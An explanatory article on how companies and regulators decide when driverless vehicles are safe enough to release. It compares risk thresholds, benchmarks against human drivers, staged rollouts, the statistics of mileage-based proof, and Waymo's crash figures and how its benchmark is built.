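# Cautious deployment of automated vehicles: conservative risk thresholds and staged rollouts

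## Driverless vehicles and the decision to release them

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Companies in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates now run taxi services with nobody in the driver's seat. These companies and the authorities that license them have had to decide when the vehicles were safe enough to carry the public and how quickly to add streets, cities and cars. No vehicle or human driver is perfectly safe, so companies and regulators must decide how much risk to accept, on how much evidence, and for how many people at once. Advocates of cautious deployment want strict safety thresholds before release and expansion in steps afterwards. The main objection is that people die on the roads every day while engineers gather evidence.

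### Assistance and automation

"Self-driving" is used loosely for two different kinds of product. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road, ready to take over at any instant. This is Level 2 on the usual scale of automation, which comes from the engineering society SAE International. The human is still the driver and is responsible for noticing if the system misses a stopped lorry. At Level 4, an automated driving system (ADS), which consists of hardware and software, performs the whole driving task under set conditions, with no human driver to catch its mistakes. It has to deal with the stopped lorry itself and, if it cannot carry on, bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help.

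Remote staff can still step in when a driverless car meets a problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks companies should be more open about this. "There is a lot of human components behind the scenes," Reimer told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

The "set conditions" in the definition are called the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed the ADS. A Level 4 taxi may be ready for the dry streets of one city but not for a mountain pass in snow, so any claim that a driverless car is safe has to specify where it drives. Even within one city, the kind of road matters. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused them in all its markets a year later,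 after several of its cars drove into a construction closure, but its cars kept operating on surface streets.

Engineering cannot reduce the danger to zero. The risk that remains after the developer has taken all its design and testing measures is called residual risk. Some of it comes from hazards that engineers understand but cannot eliminate, such as a child who runs out from between parked cars too close for the vehicle to stop. The rest comes from situations nobody anticipated, and is much harder to estimate because those situations tend to turn up only in actual driving.

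Rider-only miles, which are driven on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle, are stronger evidence than miles with a test driver aboard. A test driver may take the wheel before a crash, which leaves it unclear whether the car would have crashed. The name is a little misleading because it also covers miles without a passenger, such as those driven on the way to a pickup. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

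Waymo had logged 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, a distance that Americans together drive in about 43 minutes. The total covers only Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and excludes the cities that Waymo has opened more recently.

### The human record

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles travelled (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). For the first half of 2026, it estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, press release, November 2026). Deaths are rare relative to the distance driven, at roughly one per 100 million miles. At the 2025 rate,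 someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would need about 9,000 years to cover the distance in which one death is expected.

The figure is an average over very different kinds of driving, including motorcycles and lorries, drunk and sober drivers, and rural highways and city streets. It covers pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. NHTSA estimated a 2025 rate of 0.47 in Rhode Island and 1.59 in New Mexico. A car that matched the national average would be safer than the average vehicle in New Mexico but more dangerous than the average vehicle in Rhode Island.

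The average also changes over time. It was 1.38 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2021 and had fallen by a fifth by 2025, while humans still did almost all of the driving. "As safe as a human driver" has therefore recently become a harder standard to meet.

### Where driverless services run

Waymo leads in the United States. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities at the start of September, and a blog post, The Last Driver License Holder's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026), counted 15 metropolitan areas in October. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, most of them in California, where the state regulator's data show about 357,000 a week in September. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report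 cited by Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Within a week in late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage across five areas where it already ran without drivers. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, compared that addition to Tesla's entire Robotaxi zone in Houston.

The Chinese search company Baidu runs a robotaxi service that it calls Apollo Go outside China. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), which draws on the company's quarterly results, reports that the service had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 and had covered more than 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles). That total is for "autonomous" driving, which may include trips with someone in the driver's seat, so it is not directly comparable with Waymo's rider-only miles. Not all 30 cities have driverless taxis. Shenzhen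 and Dubai do, but London is still at the road-test stage. In Wuhan, where Baidu had offered driverless rides since 2022, the service stopped taking paying passengers after a number of its cars came to a halt at the end of March. It has been resuming in phases, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (潮涌AI, 2026).

### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether to release a driverless vehicle can make two opposite mistakes. They can release a vehicle that is more dangerous than the driving it replaces, killing people who would have lived, or hold back a safer one, so that people die in crashes it would have avoided.

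The same arithmetic covers both. If human driving causes h deaths per mile, the vehicle causes r, and the fleet drives M miles in place of human drivers, then release changes the number of deaths by

(r − h) × M

Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, a round number for a busy taxi, the fleet would cover a billion miles a year. Human drivers at the 2025 rate would cause 11 deaths over that distance. Cars twice as dangerous would cause 22, so releasing them would add 11 deaths a year. If the cars were instead half as dangerous as human drivers, releasing them would prevent five or six deaths a year, and those deaths would occur in each year of delay.

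Nobody knows r when the decision has to be made. A stricter threshold makes a bad release less likely but a mistaken refusal more likely. Only better evidence makes both errors less likely. But evidence takes time to collect, and some of the most useful kind comes only from driverless operation on public roads, which is what the decision would permit.

Deaths caused by releasing a bad vehicle are easier to identify than deaths caused by holding back a good one. Investigators can name the victim of a bad release and trace the death to a particular car and its software, but no one can tell which of the 36,640 would have lived if a good vehicle had been released. Critics of caution rightly say that this difference affects publicity, not how much the deaths matter. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have estimated that waiting for a nearly perfect vehicle could lead to hundreds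 of thousands of additional deaths over some decades.

There are better reasons for treating the two mistakes differently, though not all of them favour caution. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a single fault can appear in many of them at once, whereas a bad human driver's faults are confined to that driver. This is a reason for caution. On the other side, a mistaken refusal produces no evidence that it was mistaken. If a dangerous fleet is on the road, somebody will eventually count the crashes, but a safe fleet can be kept off the road for years without anyone learning how much harm the refusal did.

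### What the case for caution claims

People who argue for caution usually make three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

One is about the threshold, which would require a driverless vehicle to be safer than the average human driver, not just as safe. Reimer accepts human drivers as a reasonable starting point for measurement, but told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. Taken literally, even one order of magnitude would mean a tenfold reduction, to about 0.11 deaths per 100 million miles. For comparison, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a five- to sixfold reduction. Part of the reasoning is that the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, careful driver would be less safe in a vehicle that only matched it.

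Another claim is that, whatever the threshold, the developer should have to prove that the vehicle meets it, rather than the authorities having to prove that it doesn't. This burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. A fleet twice as dangerous as the average driver would still have about one chance in three of driving 50 million miles without killing anyone. With only that record to go on, the vehicle would be kept off the road if the burden were on the developer, but allowed to keep driving if it were on the regulator. California has put the burden on Waymo for freeway driving, by keeping the state's restrictions in place until the company can show that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

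The remaining claim is that exposure, meaning the number of miles and people subject to the residual risk, should grow in steps small enough to reverse. Waymo's rollout in Dallas is a fair example. The company opened there in February 2026 to people on an interest list and carried nearly 150,000 of them before it let anyone with the app hail a car in August. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a series of short company notices, described driverless testing on the city's freeways as the last step before offering those routes to the public. Reversing a step means going back to a smaller area or fleet. The steps should be small because reversing one does nothing for anyone already hurt.

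Someone can support a staged rollout but reject the stricter risk threshold. A mayor might think it is enough for a driverless car to kill no more people per mile than the average driver, because the city would be no worse off and residents who cannot drive would gain a way to get around. But she might not know whether the car meets even that standard. As far as she can tell, it could be half as dangerous as the average driver or twice as dangerous. She might therefore license 100 cars when the company had asked for 20,000.

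Her 100 cars, at 50,000 miles each, cover five million miles in a year. Waymo puts the rate of injury crashes for human drivers where it operates at 3.77 per million miles. If her city is similar, human drivers would have about 19 such crashes over that distance, the dangerous car about 38, and the safe car about nine. Chance is very unlikely to account for the gap between 38 and nine, so by the end of the year she can tell which car she has, at least for injuries. She has to assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

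Crash reports take time to arrive and be investigated, which weakens the company's possible reply that 20,000 cars would drive those five million miles in two days and that she could then withdraw them if the numbers were bad. If the reports and investigations took three months, 20,000 dangerous cars would by then have killed nearly three more people than human drivers would have killed over the same miles. For 100 cars, the expected excess is about a hundredth of one death. But if the car turns out to be the safe one, limiting the trial to 100 cars means losing the five or six lives that the full fleet would have saved during the trial year. A mayor who was already almost sure of the car might reasonably reject that limit.

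The opposite combination is also possible. Her counterpart in the next city could require cars to be ten times as safe as the average driver, accept simulations and closed-track tests as proof, and then let the company release all 20,000 in one morning.

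## What counts as safe enough

Both mayors compared their cars with the average human driver. Lawmakers and engineers have proposed several other standards, and a vehicle can pass one while failing another. The main ones are the absence of unreasonable risk, a positive risk balance, the standard of a careful and competent driver, a fixed multiple of human safety, and a maximum rate of deaths per hour or per mile.

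### Unreasonable risk

Engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Something can be safe under this definition and still carry some risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, call this a relative notion of safety. The everyday notion is closer to absolute, with "safe" meaning free of danger. Nolte and colleagues warn that rules based on the absolute notion could keep automated vehicles off the road altogether, because no developer can foresee every situation on a public street.

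The phrase "unreasonable risk" leaves open how much risk is reasonable. US law uses it to define motor vehicle safety, but NHTSA mostly decides what is unreasonable when it investigates defects and breaches of its standards, as the advocacy group Consumer Reports (2026) told the agency in February. By then the vehicles are already on the road. The standards don't help much either. The RAND researchers Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* that an automated vehicle could comply with all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall".

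The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defined risk as unreasonable if it was higher overall than with "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. A robotaxi would therefore have to be at least as safe as an ordinary taxi on the same streets. The Commission amended several of the regulation's definitions in March 2026 to align them with United Nations rules. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane-keeping also uses the term "unreasonable risk" but compares the system with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle, so the system has to match a good driver rather than an ordinary one.

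### Less harm overall

A positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. The idea goes back to the BMVI Ethics Commission, which Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed in 2016. The commission published its report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, in June 2017. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, lists among its key findings that automated driving is "an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers".

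That sentence is about when automation becomes a duty. If it is turned around and used as a condition of release, it rules out any vehicle that fails to reduce harm. But it is vague about what to count. A scraped bumper and a death both count as accidents, and a vehicle could have fewer minor accidents but more fatal ones.

Automated vehicles can cause less harm per mile and still increase total harm. The formula (r − h) × M assumes that each automated mile replaces a human one, but nearly half of Waymo's California miles are empty. Suppose someone gives up driving to work and takes a robotaxi, which drives one empty mile for every mile with the passenger. If the taxi's death rate per mile is 30 per cent lower than the commuter's, the journey now carries 1.4 times the old risk (2 × 0.7). The switch saves lives only if the taxi's death rate per mile is less than half the commuter's. A reduction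 as large as the one Waymo reports for injury crashes would easily meet that threshold.

Under section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the government must frame its safety principles so that overall road safety in Great Britain will be better with automated vehicles "than it would otherwise be".

### The careful and competent driver

The same section of the Act sets a second aim, that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The section is not yet in force. The UK's Department for Transport published a draft of the principles in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the minister cannot authorise vehicles under the Act until Parliament approves a final version. Also in June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. These also require an ADS to match or exceed a competent human driver,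 according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

Nobody has said exactly who this driver is. The British draft describes someone who controls the vehicle, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, deals safely with other road users, and adapts to the road and the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is more specific in its work on lane-keeping systems, where the driver is someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The UN rules treat the driver as a "general concept". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they had applied the concept. They could model a reference driver, list the required behaviours or combine the two, and regulators would not presume that any approach is better than another.

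Consumer Reports objects that comparing an automated vehicle with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria that a manufacturer can certify against and a regulator can check. The objection is fair, because a company that picks its own reference driver has an incentive to pick a mediocre one.

The British department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected the idea because the first deployments in Britain will be too small to yield statistically significant results, the quality of police collision records varies by region, and the minister must decide before crash figures are available. It also declined to require more than careful and competent driving, because industry respondents said nobody had defined a higher standard and the department expected such a standard to delay the vehicles and their safety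 benefits.

This approach relies heavily on the department's belief that if vehicles behave as careful and competent drivers do, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and the roads will be safer as a result. A driving examiner makes much the same inference about a learner after less than an hour on the road, but the examiner already knows a good deal about people. A learner who copes with a busy roundabout will almost certainly recognise a person lying in the road, whereas an ADS that copes with the roundabout may not. The behavioural test therefore has to cover far more situations for software than for a human learner.

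Earlier, Britain's law reform bodies had proposed two alternatives: a vehicle safer than the average driver, or one as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The fault-based standard can miss crashes that an automated car provokes by stopping, because the driver who hits it from behind may be legally at fault. RAND researchers Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar found that more than half of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2018 involved a rear-end collision, at a time when these vehicles most often responded to confusion by stopping. They proposed a measure called roadmanship, which covers both driving without creating hazards and responding well to hazards that others create.

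### Which human

Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, roughly estimated the difference between an average driver and a careful one, using a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over three years and 30 million miles. Cameras and sensors in the cars captured minor crashes that are never reported to the police. Analysts examined the crashes, along with thousands of short samples of uneventful driving, and noted whether the driver was drunk, tired, distracted or taking risks.

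Goodall calls driving with none of these faults "model driving". It accounted for an estimated 18.7 per cent of the driving but only 12.3 per cent of the crashes. Model drivers had 1,347 crashes per 100 million miles, 33 per cent fewer than the 2,020 for all drivers together.

Attention accounts for nearly all of the gap. Removing drunk driving alone lowers the rate only to 2,010, whereas attentive drivers, whatever their other faults, had a rate of 1,350. Inattention may not outrank drunk driving as a cause of deaths, because the study counted low-speed bumps that did no damage, and alcohol plays a much larger part in fatal crashes than in minor ones. If deaths did fall by the same third, the model driver's rate would be about 0.73 per 100 million miles, against the American average of 1.10. A car with a rate of 0.9 would then have a positive risk balance but be less safe than a careful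 human driver.

A car that was only as safe as the average driver would protect drunk drivers at the expense of careful ones. The total number of deaths might stay the same, but different people would die. Goodall describes such a car as statistically somewhere between drunk and sober, and thinks introducing it would be irresponsible.

Drivers with a child in the rear seat had 673 crashes per 100 million miles, half the rate for model driving. Some of the difference may reflect who these drivers are and when they travel, but the lower rate suggests that "careful" could reasonably mean something stricter than sober, rested and alert.

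The choice of human driver as a benchmark matters less when a vehicle has a large safety margin. In Waymo's areas, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Reducing that rate by a third to approximate a model driver gives about 2.5. Waymo's reported record works out at about 0.7, so it would pass on injuries under either benchmark. A newcomer that was 20 per cent better than the average driver would pass only the average-driver benchmark.

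### Multiples and rates

Some people would avoid the argument over reference drivers by demanding a fixed multiple of average human safety. Goodall collected proposals ranging from twice as safe to 100 times as safe. A multiple leaves room for error in the evidence, and a large enough one (1.5, on Goodall's figures) protects the careful passenger as well as the average one. Factors of ten or 100 need some other justification, which their advocates rarely give.

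One attempt to define "safe enough" starts from NHTSA's estimate that driver error contributes to 94 per cent of crashes. If software made no such errors, the reasoning goes, it should be about 17 times as safe as a human driver. But Goodall points out that a 94 per cent reduction would require taking all human drivers off the road, because they would still run into automated cars.

A multiple also changes when its benchmark changes. A car that was exactly twice as safe as the American average in 2021 would have had a rate of 0.69 deaths per 100 million miles. At that same rate, it would be only 1.6 times as safe as the 2025 average.

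A maximum rate stays fixed. The best-known example is in a footnote to the European regulation, which suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an "indicative" criterion for bringing an ADS to market. Aviation engineers work with 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. The European figure isn't binding, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar services.

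Comparing the figure with human driving means converting hours into miles, and the result depends on speed:

deaths per mile = deaths per hour ÷ average speed in miles per hour

At an average of 30 mph, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour comes to 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, or 0.33 per 100 million miles.

| Average speed | Deaths allowed per 100 million miles | Share of the US human rate in 2025 (1.10) |
|---|---|---|
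| 15 mph | 0.67 | 61% |
| 30 mph | 0.33 | 30% |
| 60 mph | 0.17 | 15% |

At that speed, the 20,000 robotaxis in the earlier example could cause about three deaths a year under this limit, compared with 11 for human drivers. The two rates are equal only at an average speed of about 9 mph, so the European figure is considerably stricter than the American average for almost any real service.

The European figure comes from aggregated data on current EU road accidents, according to guidance from the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre. It does not mean that regulators expect automated cars to be three times as safe as the drivers around them. That ratio comes from a comparison with the American average, which includes rural highways and motorcycles, and most western European countries have lower death rates to begin with. The JRC adds that the accident data do not reflect how careful,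 competent drivers perform, which the regulation asks manufacturers to consider where they can.

An hourly risk limit also allows a slower car to expose its passenger and everyone nearby to more risk on the same journey. A six-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 30 mph and 24 minutes at 15 mph, so the slower car is allowed twice the risk. A limit per mile makes more sense for a taxi service, whose purpose is to get people from one place to another.

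Who should choose the number is also disputed. The regulation lets manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, which the approval authority then assesses. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning body, argued in its comments on the draft that regulators should instead set the acceptable level and manufacturers should demonstrate that they meet it.

### A fleet that kills more pedestrians

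A fleet could meet any threshold based on totals and still put some road users at greater risk. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people over some distance, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet would kill 50, 20 in vehicles and 30 on foot. The fleet would halve total deaths but kill 50% more pedestrians.

The fleet has a positive risk balance and is twice as safe as the human average. It would also satisfy the 2022 European definition of reasonable risk, which considers occupants and other road users together. It would probably fail in Britain, where the draft principles call for developers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". *Automated vehicles* adds that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. The word "disproportionate" is still open to dispute, since a company could argue that ten more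 pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 60 fewer deaths in cars.

The case against the fleet is that it unfairly shifts harm from people in vehicles to pedestrians who were only crossing the road. But refusing the fleet to spare ten pedestrians would mean 60 other people die, and they have families too. A regulator could often avoid this choice by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). If the company first ran its cars on freeways, where almost nobody walks, it could keep much of the benefit while its engineers worked on making the cars safer around pedestrians.

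Protecting every group separately creates a statistical problem. If a vehicle were exactly as safe as human drivers for each of ten groups, its record would very probably look worse than the human record for at least one group by chance alone. A regulator who refused approval over any apparent increase in risk would refuse nearly every vehicle, so the rule needs some allowance for chance.

Waymo's reported results are the opposite of the example. The British department cites company research covering 56.7 million rider-only miles to January 2025, in which Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists. Other companies use different sensors and software, so they may not reduce the same kinds of crashes.

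### A fleet that keeps making the same mistake

Suppose a fleet kills five people over a billion miles, where human drivers would kill 11. Three of the five die because a software error sends cars at speed into clearly marked road closures, where any competent driver would have stopped. Such errors do occur, and one at a road closure led Waymo to pause its freeway service.

The fleet passes again on totals alone, but it would fail under some existing rules. The European regulation sets performance requirements for particular situations as well as a general test of risk. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses at walking pace in plain view, however low the overall death rate. American defect law works similarly after release. NHTSA must order a remedy for a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even in a vehicle that meets every federal standard.

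How the UN rules should treat such errors is less settled. The engineering society SAE, in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), proposed wording that would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was. Under that wording, a very rare error might be acceptable even if it looked foolish on video.

That is reasonable, because frequency and severity determine how many people die. But frequency depends on where the cars drive. If the same fleet moved to a city with four times as many road closures, the error would kill 12 people over a billion miles instead of three. With the two deaths from other causes, the total would be 14, which is worse than human drivers. Anyone who had examined the individual crashes in the first city could have foreseen this, but not from the average alone.

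### Koopman's objection and the reply

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that lowering average risk is not enough to make automated vehicles safe. In his view, a vehicle is not safe if it shifts risk onto pedestrians or drives in a way that would be negligent in a human, even if it causes less harm overall. Courts treat people similarly. A driver who runs a red light still has to answer for it, even if their quick reactions have prevented ten crashes.

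Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen have proposed replacing definitions of safety that consider only net harm. Their definition of risk accounts for how much a loss matters to the people it affects, and it includes losses beyond injury and damage, such as wider harm to society. Nolte and colleagues agree that a narrow technical definition leaves things out but doubt that a new one is necessary. They argue that established definitions of risk already allow for broader kinds of harm, and that adding the term "loss" mostly moves the difficulty from one word to another. They may well be right about the vocabulary, but that doesn't affect Koopman's main point, which is about whether lives saved in one place can make up for a particular kind of death in another.

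One objection to extra conditions is that they can lead to more deaths. An extra condition only makes a difference when it keeps out a vehicle that would otherwise have passed. If that vehicle would have halved the death rate, five or six more people die for every billion miles that humans drive in its place. Conditions aimed at visible mistakes might also encourage developers to build cars that stop at any uncertainty and cause crashes behind them.

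The strength of this argument depends on whether engineers can fix the fault. For the road closures, the useful comparison is with the same fleet after a repair, which would kill two people per billion miles instead of five. If the repair takes three months and the cars can avoid roadworks in the meantime, insisting on it does little harm. If the repair would take years and the cars had no way to avoid closures, holding back the whole fleet would mean six additional deaths per billion miles, which would be hard to justify. Koopman's conditions are therefore more convincing as grounds for restricting a fleet and ordering repairs than as an absolute bar to release.

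The fleet that kills more pedestrians is a harder case. In a dense city centre, no restriction would keep the cars away from people on foot, and a repair might be years away. Someone would have to decide whether saving 60 lives inside vehicles can justify ten more deaths outside them, and they could not settle that by running more test miles.

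## What mileage can prove and what the record shows

Test miles can show how often a fleet hurts people, but estimating the death rate takes a great deal of driving because deaths are so rare per mile.

### Driving without a death

The simplest test requires a fleet to drive a set distance without a single death. Suppose its true death rate is R per mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − R, and the chance of getting through n of them in a row is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−Rn) when R is tiny. The test has to be long enough that a fleet no better than human drivers would probably fail it. For a confidence level C, the chance of a lucky pass should be only 1 − C:

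e^(−Rn) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the distance:

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, took R from the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and almost identical to the rate for 2025. For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.00, so

n = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

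The 3.00 is also the average number of deaths that human drivers would cause over the same 275 million miles. To pass, a fleet must cause no deaths over a distance in which human drivers would cause three on average. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths and pass only 22 per cent of the time. One that was ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four. After a single death, a fleet would have to reach a total of about 435 million miles without another to give the same confidence.

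"95 per cent confidence" means that a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. People often misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the fleet is safer than human drivers, but that chance also depends on how likely the fleet was to be safer before it drove any miles.

### Measuring the rate

A clean record puts a ceiling on the death rate without showing how far below the ceiling the rate lies. To measure the rate itself, somebody has to count deaths, and small counts vary a lot by chance. If a fleet has x deaths, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96√x, which as a share of the count is 1.96/√x. Setting that share to 20 per cent gives

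x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

Measuring a death rate precisely requires many deaths to happen first. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and for crashes of all kinds, which are much more common. All the distances below assume 95 per cent confidence.

| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
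|---|---|---|---|
| With no events at all, to show that the rate is no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles exceed every distance in the injury and crash columns, but fall just short of the smallest distance for deaths.

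Smaller safety improvements take more miles to demonstrate. Demonstrating a death rate 5 per cent below the human one would take 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". If a fleet's death rate were 80 per cent lower, there would be a better than 85 per cent chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers within about 580 million miles. Human drivers would average more than six deaths over that distance, so the fleet could have two and still be shown to be safer.

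Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure assumes a fleet of 100 cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, the software engineer Jones (2025) called the figure "just silly" and pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the required distance in 14 years. Jones is right about fleets already in service. At a billion miles a year, Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 cars would take about nine years. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before carrying the public, and no company runs 100,000 test cars. The objection therefore doesn't undermine their conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release.

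### Starting from a belief

Before a road test begins, engineers have already reviewed the car's design, run it in simulation and tested its back-up systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much this earlier knowledge can reduce the mileage needed to show that the car is safe. It uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which draws the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with the evidence and a few stated prior beliefs. Under the paper's assumptions, 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, would be enough for 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle was at least as safe as human drivers.

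The reduction in required miles depends on a strong prior belief. Before any driving on public roads, the assessor must be 90 per cent confident that the vehicle is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers, with no more than one death in about nine billion miles. Road testing then only has to raise confidence from 90 to 95 per cent. If the assessor starts with 10 per cent confidence in the hundredfold target, the required distance rises to 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure.

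Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong confidence might come from backing up a car's machine-learning software with a simple, separate safety system that does little more than stop the car. Engineers could verify that system by conventional methods. This might justify confidence that the car will seldom fail in ways the back-up can catch. It is weaker support for a claim about all deaths, because a drunk driver can still hit a car that works perfectly.

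### Waymo's figures

Waymo compares its crashes through June 2026 with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. Its published percentages and differences imply roughly these totals:

| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

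These totals include crashes that other people caused.

The 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is based on hundreds of events, so chance cannot explain it, but the 95 per cent reduction in serious ones is based on only three. A count of three is consistent with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the real reduction could plausibly be as high as 99 per cent or as low as 85, which would still be a very large improvement.

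The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes with injuries, from 169 to 88, and these make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

The reduction in injury crashes also varies across cities, mainly because human crash rates do. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, the reported reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles, and its size depends heavily on how the benchmark is constructed.

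### How the benchmark works

The benchmark starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Researchers keep only passenger vehicles and the kinds of road the service uses, and they leave out freeways. They then make three choices that affect the result.

The comparisons between Waymo and human drivers count vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but each driver has had one. When a Waymo collides with a human driver's car, only the Waymo counts toward the company's rate. Comparing Waymo's rate of vehicles in crashes with the human rate of crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

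They also adjust for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for this raises the human rate by almost half, from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries include no such correction.

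Finally, they weight the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because robotaxis work where customers are, in dense districts with more crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that this weighting raised San Francisco's expected crash rate more than 30 per cent above the county average after the commercial launch. Without either this weighting or the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in that city would still be roughly 80 per cent.

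Another difficulty is that Waymo's cars drive many miles empty, and a crash in an empty car puts fewer people at risk. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off have fallen by the same 82 per cent. This suggests that empty cars explain little of the improvement.

### Checks from outside

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives in the crash reports that all operators of driverless vehicles must file with NHTSA.

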